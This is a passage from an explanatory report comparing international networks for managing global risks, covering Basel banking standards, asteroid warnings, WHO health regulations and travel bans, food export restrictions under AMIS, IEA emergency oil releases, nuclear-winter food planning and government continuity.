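The rules may not be sufficient even where countries adopt them. The standards are meant for internationally active banks, so the United States was free to exempt Silicon Valley Bank from the full short-term liquidity rule before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Credit Suisse failed the same month, days after Swiss authorities said it met its capital and liquidity requirements.

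Asteroid and rescue networks lack this market pressure. Investors don't charge a government more interest for having no asteroid plan, and a country with poor rescue teams doesn't lose access to anything. If these networks adopted peer review, it would rely on embarrassment alone, unless lenders or insurers began to consider the results.

### False alarms

People who must act on IAWN's warnings can reasonably complain that IAWN bears little of the burden when a danger disappears. By then, officials have spent time on it and the public has worried. After an amateur put a fairly accurate map of the impact corridor online, a newspaper redrew the corridor across several countries that were not at risk, and smaller papers copied the mistake. The problem may grow, because two new observatories should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as today's telescopes do. If warnings become frequent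 and always end in an all-clear, governments may stop reading them.

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of warnings, but it could also delay the warning for an asteroid that really was on course for the Earth. Its estimated chance of impact would also pass through 1% and then 3%, and observers might lose sight of it for years before the figure reached 10%. Faster follow-up is a better remedy. Webb's observations in 2026 settled the lunar question two years before telescopes on the ground could have tried. IAWN could also publish a running record of its warnings, showing the chance at the time of each one and the eventual result. After enough cases, governments could check whether events with a stated chance of 1% happen about once in a hundred times, which would be fairer than treating every miss as a mistake.

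### Powerful members

IAWN also relied on NASA to issue the warning. According to Borzych, NASA's head of science directed IAWN's coordinating officer, Kelly Fast, on 29 January to go ahead with the notification. A new US administration, unfamiliar with the procedure, had taken office nine days earlier. There is no sign that anybody tried to stop the warning, but an international network should not need permission from one member's management to issue one.

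NASA could not easily have hidden the danger, because two of the three centres that calculated the chance of impact are in Europe and the results were already on public websites. But only the formal notice to every government started the UN's procedure. IAWN could reduce the risk that this notice is not sent by authorising an officer at another agency to send it if NASA's officer does not do so within an agreed time.

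Critics of the Basel Committee worry about the influence of big banks as well as big countries. Basel II, the version before the crisis, let the largest banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. The banks had lobbied for this, and their models often produced lower figures. The final part of Basel III limits the benefit by preventing a bank's models from reducing its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. This is a real correction, but it came after the crisis, and some of the countries delaying it have the most influential banks.

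### Influence without a vote

In January 2017 Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican in the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, that officials were negotiating financial rules abroad without transparency, accountability or proper authority. Yellen replied that international standards have no effect in the United States unless American regulators adopt them through the domestic process, which includes public comment.

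Yellen was right about the law, and the long US delay over the rest of Basel III shows that a country can refuse. But McHenry's objection has some force, because by the time regulators invite the public to comment, officials from dozens of authorities have settled on a compromise, and changing one part may upset the rest. Regulators could address this by telling their parliaments, before negotiations begin, what they intend to seek. The Committee already publishes drafts for comment, but banks can afford far more lawyers to respond to them than depositors can.

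Yellen's reply is less convincing for countries outside the Committee. Until 2009 its members came almost entirely from rich economies, yet many poorer countries adopted its standards to reassure investors and foreign regulators. Their officials had no part in writing the rules, although their parliaments could vote on them. The Committee has since admitted large emerging economies such as Brazil, China and India, and the FSB consults non-members through regional groups. Most countries still have no vote in either body, and if a small one rejects a standard, its banks may pay more to borrow abroad.

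## Do governments follow health advice in an emergency?

A Basel standard binds a country's banks only after that country adopts it. The International Health Regulations already legally bind 196 states, but the travel advice that WHO issues under them is optional. In an epidemic, a government therefore has both legal deadlines to meet and advice it is free to ignore, so researchers can compare how it treats each.

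### From a first report to an international emergency

When a hospital or laboratory reports something unusual and urgent, national officials have 48 hours to assess whether the event is serious, is unexpected, could spread abroad, or might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. It must always report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox and SARS.

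WHO can also act on news reports, messages from doctors and other unofficial information. It asks the government to confirm what is happening, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argues that states have less reason to hide outbreaks when WHO may hear of them anyway.

If an event looks serious enough, WHO's Director-General consults an Emergency Committee but decides himself whether to declare an emergency. In July 2022 most members of the committee on mpox opposed a declaration, but Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus made one anyway.

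A declaration must come with temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. WHO has traditionally advised against closing borders. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) reports that WHO had used these recommendations only once to call for any border measure beyond screening departing travellers. That was in 2014, when it asked countries exporting polio to stop people leaving without proof of vaccination.

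A state can lawfully take stricter measures than WHO advises, including on travel, if it meets the conditions in Article 43 of the regulations. The measures must rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel no more than the reasonable alternatives would. If the state turns people or goods away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measures within three months.

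| Step | Who acts | Deadline | Duty or advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing an urgent event | National health officials | 48 hours | Legal duty |
| Notifying WHO | The state | 24 hours after the assessment | Legal duty |
| Answering WHO's questions about an unofficial report | The state | 24 hours for a first reply | Legal duty |
| Advising on whether to declare an emergency | The Emergency Committee | None | Advice to the Director-General |
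| Declaring an emergency | The Director-General | None | A legal power, which he need not use |
| Responding to temporary recommendations | Every state | None | Advice |
| Justifying stricter travel measures | The state that imposes them | 48 hours | Legal duty |

### Travel bans during the Ebola epidemic

WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency on 8 August 2014. It asked the affected countries to screen departing travellers for fever and advised all other countries against general travel bans. People with Ebola become infectious only once they have symptoms, so exit screening could stop many travellers who might infect others on the journey.

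*Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) found that 58 of the 187 states with usable information (31%) had exceeded or disregarded WHO's travel advice. Forty-three (23%) barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and the other 15 imposed lesser restrictions, such as quarantine or a medical certificate. Among WHO's regions, bans were most common in the Americas and Africa. Romania was the only European country to impose one. The data came from searches of government, travel and news websites in March and April 2015, and from emails to embassies when the results were unclear.

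The number at the height of the epidemic may have been higher, because the search took place seven months after the declaration and some states had already relaxed their rules. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, followed the epidemic from March 2014 to January 2015 and found that 44 of WHO's 194 member states had imposed restrictions, including visa restrictions, cancelled flights and demands for medical certificates. The two studies used different periods and definitions, but both found that most governments did not impose restrictions that WHO had advised against.

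Worsnop also found that only Gambia and Bahrain had imposed barriers before WHO's declaration. The other 42 states acted on or after 9 August, the day after the declaration, and almost half of the 44 imposed barriers within two weeks of it. Yet the epidemic had been severe for months, and Médecins Sans Frontières had called it unprecedented on 31 March. After adjusting for the number of cases, about 1.3 more countries a day imposed barriers in those two weeks than at other times.

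### COVID-19

When WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, it again advised against travel restrictions. This time every state eventually went against the advice. Worsnop and Grépin's team dated each state's first border restriction, counting quarantines, entry and visa bans, suspended flights and closed borders, but not travel warnings or health screening. They found that 27 states (14%) had imposed one before the declaration, almost half had by 7 February, and every state had by 24 March.

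The first weeks look very different under a broader definition of travel measures. *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024) also counts screening and travel warnings, and found that over 60% of WHO member states had taken some measure before the declaration. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, took the earliest measure in the dataset when it began targeting travellers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The dataset covers 11,431 measures in 2020, but it relies heavily on news reports because few governments told WHO everything they were doing.

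New restrictions first peaked after the emergency declaration, and later rose much higher after 11 March, when WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic. Worsnop and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for the number of cases, media coverage and other major events. WHO's announcements may not have caused the restrictions, since governments and WHO were reacting to the same alarming news. But countries including Argentina, Jamaica, Japan and the United States cited one of the announcements when they restricted travel. They evidently trusted WHO's judgement of the danger more than its advice on how to respond.

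### Why governments went further

On 3 February 2020 Seif Al-Abri, a senior health official in Oman, told a national aviation committee that WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Within half an hour, the cabinet decided to suspend flights to and from China. Eaton and Humphreys (2020) report in *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* that Al-Abri learned of the suspension soon after leaving the meeting.

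In 2009, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers during the H1N1 flu pandemic despite WHO's advice. Some banned pork, although people could not catch the virus from eating it. A travel ban is quick to announce and shows voters that their government is acting. If the government leaves the border open and an infected traveller starts an outbreak, voters can easily blame it. *Domestic Politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* argues that governments used the barriers as political cover.

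Advice works well when governments want the same thing and only need to know how to achieve it. A health ministry deciding which symptoms to screen for has good reason to follow WHO's advice. Advice against travel bans works less well because each country benefits when others keep their borders open but may want to close its own. Worsnop argues that better information cannot solve this problem unless governments also face consequences for ignoring the advice.

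In practice, states have faced almost no penalty for going beyond WHO's advice. WHO could have publicly named those that did so during H1N1 and Ebola, but it depends on its members for money and cooperation and chose not to. The United States, the main target of the H1N1 pork bans, seems to have done little more than warn the countries responsible.

Some governments took WHO's advice against travel restrictions seriously. Canada kept its borders open at first, and its chief public health officer said "we'll be called to account if we do anything different", according to *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Some provincial premiers complained that the delay in closing the borders was helping the virus spread. Voters may also be more open to WHO's reasoning than politicians expect. Grépin and colleagues cite a US study in which people who learned of WHO's position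 became less supportive of travel restrictions.

### Were early restrictions always a mistake?

The Ebola bans were hard to defend because they made it harder to send staff and supplies to the countries that needed them, and some gave a false sense of security. For example, Afghanistan required visitors to have a doctor's certificate that they did not have Ebola. But symptoms can take 21 days to appear, and a test may remain negative until the third day of symptoms, so a doctor could have honestly certified an infected traveller as free of Ebola.

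People could spread COVID-19 without symptoms, so temperature checks at airports were a poor defence. WHO tolerated screening, which later reviews found had little benefit, but advised against stronger measures that might have helped. It softened its position on 11 February 2020, saying that significant restrictions might be justified early in an outbreak if they gave countries time to prepare. It still wanted governments to keep any restrictions short and review them regularly.

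New Zealand stopped local transmission of COVID-19 by June 2020. It had closed its border to almost all foreigners on 19 March, quarantined returning residents and imposed a strict lockdown. Few countries had its advantages, which included a remote location and no land border.

Many of the early restrictions elsewhere were aimed at the wrong places. Governments concentrated on China and didn't start acting against arrivals from South Korea, Iran and Italy until late February. The United States restricted entry from China in early February, but genetic studies later traced most of New York's early infections to Europe. The evidence that Grépin and colleagues review favours quarantine combined with testing, if countries begin early and apply it to nearly all arrivals. Many poor countries couldn't do this. About 40% of high-income states closed their borders completely at some point in 2020,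 compared with almost 80% of low-income states, possibly because the poorer states had too few tests to be more selective.

The compliance figures therefore count all the governments that departed from WHO's advice, whether or not doing so was a mistake. In early 2020, some of those governments were right.

### Did legal duties work any better?

Governments appear to have treated their binding duty to justify restrictions about as casually as they treated health advice. The duty is easy to meet, since a government can keep the restriction and need only write to WHO. Even so, WHO reported on 7 February 2020 that two-thirds of the countries concerned had not officially notified it of their measures. Some may have written later, but the letters are confidential, so nobody outside WHO can check, and researchers cannot tell how many of the restrictions were unlawful.

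Governments have a mixed record of notifying WHO about outbreaks. Chinese authorities publicly reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. WHO asked for confirmation on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, a day later than the International Health Regulations allow. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* notes that these delays led to suspicions that China was playing down the outbreak.

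An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed the response to COVID-19. In May 2021 it concluded that WHO could have declared an emergency when its emergency committee first met, on 22 January 2020, instead of eight days later. But it called February a lost month, because most governments waited to see what would happen when they should have been preparing to contain the virus. An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had used the extra week. The panel recommended giving WHO the power to publish information about outbreaks without a government's consent and to send investigators at short notice.

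A separate committee reviewed the regulations, found most of them sound, and put more of the blame on governments that had not carried them out. It proposed that countries regularly review one another's preparations, much as members of the Basel Committee review one another's bank rules.

### Weak law, missing capacity and fear

Guinea needed laboratories and trained staff, not the threat of stronger penalties, to give an earlier warning of Ebola. The first patient, a two-year-old boy, fell ill there in late December 2013, but Guinea did not report the outbreak until late March 2014. Local doctors had no laboratory that could identify the virus, and a state cannot report an outbreak until someone recognises it. The International Health Regulations oblige every state to build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, originally by 2012, but by 2014 only 64 states had told WHO that they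 had done so.

China had capable laboratories in both 2003 and 2019, but during the SARS epidemic its government at first feared that disclosure would damage trade. Such fears are reasonable. South Africa quickly faced travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant. Countries that impose travel bans against WHO's advice therefore discourage others from reporting the next outbreak. A fund to compensate countries that report early might encourage reporting more than another legal duty would.

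Weak enforcement best explains why governments fail to justify their travel restrictions, since a government that can close an airport can also explain its reasons in writing. The committee that reviewed the H1N1 response in 2011 called the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural weakness of the 2005 International Health Regulations. David Nabarro, a veteran of WHO's outbreak work, told Eaton and Humphreys that WHO belongs to its member states and has only the powers they give it, and that states are reluctant to sign agreements that include penalties. Some states might not have accepted the regulations if WHO's travel advice had been binding.

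These causes often occur together. Olu (2016), in *The Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa*, lists shortages of money, staff and technical knowledge alongside political and economic worries about reporting. A poor country that lacks a laboratory may be slow to confirm an outbreak, and may then delay announcing it because it depends on tourism.

### Sending experts

WHO created the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network in 2000 to get specialists to outbreaks quickly. Its partners include public health institutes, laboratories, universities, UN agencies and charities. A country normally asks WHO for help, and the network's small secretariat at WHO asks partners for people with the skills needed. WHO and the host government choose among those the partners offer. The employer usually keeps paying the expert's salary, while WHO covers travel and living costs. The network has sent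 out several thousand people, including epidemiologists who trace how a disease is spreading and laboratory staff who confirm cases.

The network cannot enter a country uninvited. In March 2003 a WHO team investigating SARS waited in Beijing for more than a week before the Chinese government let it travel to Guangdong, the province where the disease had first appeared.

Partners can also refuse to send experts, since an institute may not want to lose its best epidemiologist for six weeks. During the Ebola epidemic, many health workers hesitated to go because nobody could guarantee to fly them out if they became infected. Airlines had also stopped serving the affected countries, which slowed every deployment. The network works best when an outbreak is confined to a few places. In early 2020, almost every partner needed its own staff, so far fewer people were available just as more countries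 wanted them. WHO's newer Global Health Emergency Corps, which WHO rehearsed in Exercise Polaris, is partly meant to have more trained people ready in every country.

### The rules in late 2026

The 2024 amendments to the regulations took effect on 19 September 2025 for most states. They create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help states carry out the regulations. Grépin and colleagues say the amendments also strengthen the process for settling disputes over travel and trade restrictions. The amendments do not make WHO's travel advice binding.

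Gian Luca Burci, formerly WHO's chief lawyer, argued in 2020 that having to choose between emergency and no emergency encouraged governments to overreact. The new alert level partly addresses his criticism. However, the largest wave of restrictions in 2020 came after WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, so declaring the new level could also prompt another round of border closures.

The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty, and Italy rejected them the same month. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had more time because they had rejected the 2022 amendments, which shortened the timetable for other countries. The new amendments were due to apply to these four from 19 September 2026 unless they rejected them. During an outbreak, WHO may therefore have to deal with neighbouring countries that have different legal duties.

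The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. No country voted against it in committee in May 2025, although 11 abstained. It needs 60 ratifications, and countries cannot ratify it until the annex on sharing pathogens is finished, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access* explains. Even once in force, the agreement would not let WHO order a lockdown or a travel ban, because its text expressly rules this out.

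Much of the dispute over the annex is about whether companies must identify themselves. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want to let researchers download genetic sequences anonymously. Anonymity would be convenient for scientists, but WHO could hardly claim vaccines from a company if it did not know that the company had used a sequence.

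In September 2026, delegates were still discussing basic matters, including which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases could take part, and to whom an advisory group should report (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Ramakrishnan, who writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, found that delegates from both rich and poor countries described the talks as calm. WHO still had no finished text in mid-November.

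### The US withdrawal

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026. It had been paying an average of $111 million a year in membership dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. WHO says the United States still owes it about $280 million. Outlook India's *US Completes Withdrawal From World Health Organization* reports that some officials regard the exit as incomplete until the United States pays, which the US government disputes.

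The United States government recalled its staff and contractors from WHO's offices and ended official participation in its committees and technical groups. The CDC had long been one of the main suppliers of experts for outbreak response. The United States plans to make separate arrangements with individual countries, but its officials admit that they have not yet replaced the lost access to other countries' data, which could give early warning of a pandemic. These arrangements will be of little use if the next dangerous virus appears in a country without one.

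WHO has also had to shrink. It cut its basic budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. It has lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. China promised an extra $500 million over five years in May 2025, but 林 reports that 17 months later there was no record of any payment. Even if China pays in full, $100 million a year would replace only about a seventh of what the United States used to give.

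## Can a network keep food, energy and government working after a catastrophe?

Governments sometimes stop food exports when prices rise, much as some close their borders to travellers in an epidemic. Both measures look like protection to voters at home, but much of the harm falls on other countries. The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) tries to prevent food panics by sharing data and bringing officials together, but it owns no grain and cannot stop an export ban. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of 32 mostly rich countries, obliges members that depend on imported oil to keep emergency stocks and can organise a joint release.

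### How AMIS works

The G20 set up the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) in 2011, after food prices had spiked twice in four years. Members adopted its terms of reference and rules of procedure at the first meeting that September, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). AMIS covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, and says its participants typically account for 80–90% of global production, consumption and trade of these crops.

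Each participating country has technical contacts who regularly send in estimates of its supply and demand. Rural 21 explains that the secretariat, whose staff come from ten international organisations, cleans the figures and makes them comparable. Experts from the participating countries then discuss them. FAO says the experts' duties include improving poor national statistics.

AMIS publishes the results in a public bulletin. Its *Market Monitor November 2025* (2025) printed AMIS's estimates beside those of the US Department of Agriculture and the International Grains Council. This was useful because a US government shutdown had prevented the department from updating its figures since 12 September.

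Senior officials meet once a year in the Rapid Response Forum, and more often if markets look dangerous. They can agree on a statement, but each government still decides whether to keep exporting.

### Two food crises

Between 2004 and mid-2008, the price of maize rose by 89%, wheat by 108% and rice by 224%, according to *Making a Difference*, which cites a 2010 report by the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). That report attributed the rise in rice prices mostly to governments' responses. There was no great shortage of rice, but India restricted exports in late 2007, Vietnam and others followed, and importers such as the Philippines hurried to buy at almost any price. Prices fell in May 2008 after Japan indicated that it might sell some of the imported rice it had in storage, before it had shipped any.

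This is the best argument for AMIS, since news about stocks was enough to calm buyers, although Japan had rice to sell and AMIS has none.

On 5 March 2022, nine days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the AMIS Rapid Response Forum held an extraordinary meeting. Food Security Portal's *Extraordinary Meeting of the AMIS Rapid Response Forum* lists both Russia and Ukraine among those present. The officials agreed to keep sharing data and stressed the importance of avoiding measures that would disrupt the food trade.

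Many governments restricted exports anyway. The number rose from 3 at the time of the invasion to 16 by early April, according to IFPRI. Indonesia, which had attended the meeting, banned palm oil exports on 28 April. India, which is not on the attendance list, banned most wheat exports on 13 May. Glauber, Laborde and Mamun, writing for IFPRI, found that at the peak in late May, 23 countries had restrictions affecting almost 17% of the calories in world food and feed trade. At the end of April 2008, the figures had been 19 countries and 15.3%. The Grocer's *As food export bans spread like wildfire* gives a higher peak of 17.2% for 2008, which would make the two crises almost equal by this measure.

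AMIS therefore did not prevent a second wave of restrictions, which at its peak was about as large as the one in 2008. AMIS may have helped to shorten the wave, since the affected share of trade had fallen to 7.3% by mid-July. The rice market, the centre of the 2008 panic, also stayed fairly calm in spring 2022, though good harvests and large Indian stocks probably explain most of that. It is not possible to be sure how much AMIS helped, because nobody can observe 2022 without its data.

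Restrictions have since become less common but more concentrated in a few countries. The November 2025 bulletin reports OECD findings that Argentina, India, Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 85% of those in force between January 2024 and June 2025. All four take part in AMIS, and all but India attended the 2022 meeting. Only 2% of the restrictions lasted less than a month and 30% had no end date, although governments often describe such measures as temporary.

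### How the IEA makes members hold oil

The IEA's stock rule comes from a treaty its founders agreed in 1974, after the previous year's oil crisis. Each member must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists Canada, Mexico and Norway as exempt because they export more oil than they import. A government can own the stocks itself, give the job to a special agency or require companies to hold them. It can keep some of the stocks abroad if the host government guarantees access.

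Other members review each country's system every five years. The IEA also runs regular exercises. One part is done entirely by email to check that officials in each capital can answer messages and supply data.

When oil supply fails, IEA staff estimate how much the market has lost and how much of that commercial stocks and spare production could replace. They consult oil producers and a board of industry experts, and the whole consultation should take a couple of days. The treaty requires members to hold oil stocks, but they must agree before releasing them. If they agree, each member contributes in proportion to its share of the group's oil consumption.

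For example, a country with net imports of 1 million barrels a day must hold 90 million barrels. If it lost 20% of its imports, or 200,000 barrels a day, its stocks would cover the gap for 450 days. If it lost all its imports, the stocks would last only 90 days.

Both figures hold only if the country can release every barrel. Companies' ordinary commercial stocks can count towards the 90 days, and some of that oil has to stay in pipes and tanks to keep refineries running. Crude oil is also little help to lorry drivers if the refineries that would turn it into diesel are damaged.

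### Six joint releases

| Date | Cause | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | The Gulf War | A plan for 2.5 million barrels a day |
| 2005 | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita | 60 million barrels |
| 2011 | The Libyan civil war | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | About 63 million barrels |
| April 2022 | The same | 120 million barrels |
| March 2026 | The war in Iran | 400 million barrels agreed, 349 million released by mid-November |

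The IEA says releases are meant to replace lost supply, not to control prices, but governments clearly hope for lower prices as well. In 2022, oil approached $140 a barrel about a week after the first release, according to BusinessLIVE's *IEA states agree to release 60-million barrels of emergency oil stocks* (2022). It fell about 5% to $101.50 on the day the IEA's director gave details of the second. Sanctions, fighting and economic news were also moving the market, so neither figure measures the effect of the releases.

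The sixth release was much larger. War broke out in Iran on 28 February 2026, and tankers almost stopped passing through the Strait of Hormuz. On 11 March all 32 members agreed to make 400 million barrels available, compared with 183 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026).

Members of the IEA pledged 426 million barrels, the agency later announced. The United States and Japan together promised almost 60% of this. Canada and Mexico, which have no compulsory stocks, offered to produce more. According to the IEA, members in Asia and Oceania could start supplying oil immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas planned to begin at the end of March.

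About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the strait before the war, so the release equalled only about 20 days of that traffic. The IEA said that reopening the strait mattered more than any amount of oil its members could release.

Countries were slow to deliver the oil they had promised. The IEA explained at the time that the agreement let each country choose a timetable to suit its circumstances, and by early October about 100 million barrels had still not reached the market. Diesel prices were then at record highs in many countries. President Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports if other governments did not release more, and on 2 October the G7 countries agreed to release 100 million barrels. JPMorgan's analysts thought most of this was oil that members had already promised in March, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m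 barrels still to come* (2026).

The IEA could not fine members that were slow to release oil. Its director, Fatih Birol, wrote to governments asking those with outstanding pledges to hurry and to put diesel first, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*. On 15 October members agreed to speed up, and some said they would release more than they had promised, Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports. By 13 November they had released 349 million barrels, and the planned total had risen to about 420 million, according to Al Bayan's *وكالة الطاقة الدولية*. The last deliveries are due by the end of February 2027, almost a year after the original decision to release stocks.

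By then the oil market was returning to surplus. Business Standard's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* attributes this mainly to recovering Gulf exports and to high prices, which had reduced demand. Releasing emergency stocks helped importers get through the months before the recovery but left less for the next crisis. The US reserve had fallen to about 284 million barrels in October, its lowest level since 1982, and could drop to 243 million, according to UA.News' *IEA accelerates oil reserve release amid tight diesel market*.

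The war also threatened food supplies, because much of the world's traded sulphur and ammonia, which are used to make fertiliser, passes through the strait. The World Bank noted that China had added to the pressure on prices by tightening its limits on fertiliser exports. Even so, AMIS's *Market Monitor July 2026* (2026) called farm markets "generally steady", and its *Market Monitor September 2026* (2026) found that crop prices were still less volatile than in a period of acute stress.

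### Why the comparison proves little about legal duties

The IEA's members accepted a legal duty to hold oil, and the oil was there when they needed it. Without that duty, some governments would probably not have paid to store it. The duty may help explain why the IEA does better, but the two arrangements differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

Food reserves are harder to run than oil reserves because grain needs dry storage, pest control and regular replacement, while oil keeps for years in underground caverns. But Switzerland maintains them by requiring companies to hold several months' supply of staple foods.

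The two networks also have different kinds of members. The IEA began as a group of oil importers with a shared interest, whereas AMIS includes large food exporters whose interests conflict with their customers' as soon as prices rise. Most of the oil disruptions began outside the IEA, but in a food crisis AMIS participants may themselves impose the export restrictions that make the shortage worse. IEA members faced the same problem in 2026, when the United States threatened to stop diesel exports, and the stock rule did not prevent the threat.

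A legal agreement can also provide too little food to matter. The ASEAN Plus Three Emergency Rice Reserve, which 13 Asian countries set up by treaty, has 787,000 tonnes of rice earmarked for emergencies, enough to feed the world's rice eaters for about half a day.

### When harvests fail everywhere

Ordinary grain stocks could not feed the world through a catastrophe that ruined harvests for several years. AMIS's forecasts from November 2025 imply that the world would end the 2025–26 season with about 853 million tonnes of wheat, maize and rice, enough for 119 days at the normal rate of use. China holds almost half of it, and other countries' stocks would last them about 80 days. People could make the grain last much longer by eating what they now feed to animals or turn into fuel, but it still would not last for years.

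A very large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could cause such a failure. Sulphur from the volcano, or soot from burning cities, would rise above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out, and block sunlight for years. After the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which was far smaller than a super-eruption, cold and wet weather destroyed crops in Europe and North America the following summer.

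Xia, Robock and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022) modelled six nuclear wars that would put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the mildest, calories from the world's main crops and fisheries fall by about 7% on average over five years. In the worst, a war between the United States and Russia, crop calories fall by about 90% within three or four years, and more than 5 billion people could starve.

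Other scientists dispute how much soot would rise that high. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found little lasting effect on the climate. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The panel is due to report in 2027. It is purely advisory, but it could give governments an agreed range of cases to plan for.

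The estimates of starvation also assume that international food trade would stop and that people would adapt very little. Rivers and colleagues (2024) found that the world could avoid much of the famine, even in the worst case, if countries kept trading, ate crops they now feed to livestock and quickly expanded production of foods that tolerate cold and darkness, such as seaweed. Jehn and colleagues (2024) calculated that seaweed farms in tropical seas could produce the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months. Most of the seaweed would have to go to animal feed and fuel, because it contains too much iodine for people to eat it as a staple. These results come from models, and nobody has ever tried to expand a food industry that fast.

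Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2023) recommend that Argentina's government include a sudden loss of sunlight in its national disaster planning, decide in advance how it would ration food and inform the public, move hardy crops to areas that would stay warm enough, and prepare to make unconventional foods. They also recommend cooperating with other countries, which would help Argentina's neighbours a great deal because the country normally grows far more grain than its people eat. But Argentina is also one of the four countries behind most of the recent export restrictions, so its neighbours can't safely assume it would keep selling.

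Keeping trade open would be much harder than in 2022. Jehn and colleagues (2025) simulated the grain trade after a war that produced 37 million tonnes of soot. Most countries lost at least half of their staple crop imports, mainly because the big exporters are in the regions that cooled the most. In 2022, governments restricted almost 17% of traded calories even though world harvests were close to normal. With harvests down by half, an exporter's government might not survive if it let grain leave the country.

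Exporters would still have one strong reason to trade, because they could not grow food for long without imports. Wilson, Prickett and Boyd (2023) estimated that New Zealand's food exports contain almost four times the energy its own people need, and that it could feed them all even after a severe nuclear winter. But its farms depend on diesel, and it has imported all its refined fuel since its only refinery closed in 2022. A network could plan and rehearse exchanges of food for fuel between particular countries, including which ports and ships to use, which would be more useful than another general promise to avoid export bans.

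### Keeping a government running

To plan for continuity, officials need to know who can authorise payments if the finance minister and her deputy are both ill, where parliament could meet, and how long the hospitals' generators would run. A country must settle these matters itself, but foreign institutions can keep copies of its data safe. Estonia, for example, stores copies of important state records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the site protections like those of a diplomatic mission. Ukraine changed its law a week before the 2022 invasion to let the government keep data on foreign servers, and then moved copies abroad.

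The Towards a Safer World network grew out of preparations for pandemic flu and tried to extend continuity planning to every hazard. Its main product was *Beyond Pandemics*, a 2011 collection of lessons on involving businesses, charities and the armed forces as well as health services. Members discussed these lessons at a conference in Rome that September. The network's few hundred volunteers had useful experience to offer when COVID-19 arrived, but the UN office that could have called them together had closed. The network shows no sign of recent activity.

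The OECD's *Recommendation on the Governance of Critical Risks* (2014) has lasted longer, probably because it belongs to a permanent organisation. It asks governments to assess all their major hazards together, put someone in charge of coordination, and encourage companies that run essential services to make continuity plans. It remains in force, and in 2018 OECD staff used it to compare the national risk assessments of 20 countries. Britain had already committed to it when Exercise Cygnus exposed weaknesses, but left most of them uncorrected.

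### The UN emergency platform

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a much more ambitious arrangement in 2021 and set out the details in March 2023. He wanted the General Assembly to give him standing authority to start an "emergency platform" after any shock that seriously harmed many countries and several parts of the economy at once. The platform would have been a set of procedures rather than a new permanent body. It would have quickly brought together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts, and asked each to promise specific help. Guterres would have consulted governments before starting it, and it would have closed after a fixed period unless he extended it.

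Guterres already had an informal model, a crisis group on food, energy and finance that he had formed in March 2022 without asking for new powers. Its work supported the talks that led to the Black Sea Grain Initiative, under which Ukraine exported almost 33 million tonnes of grain and other food between July 2022 and Russia's withdrawal a year later. This success weakened the case for standing authority, since Guterres had managed without it. But an improvised group takes time to assemble, and a different secretary-general might not have formed one.

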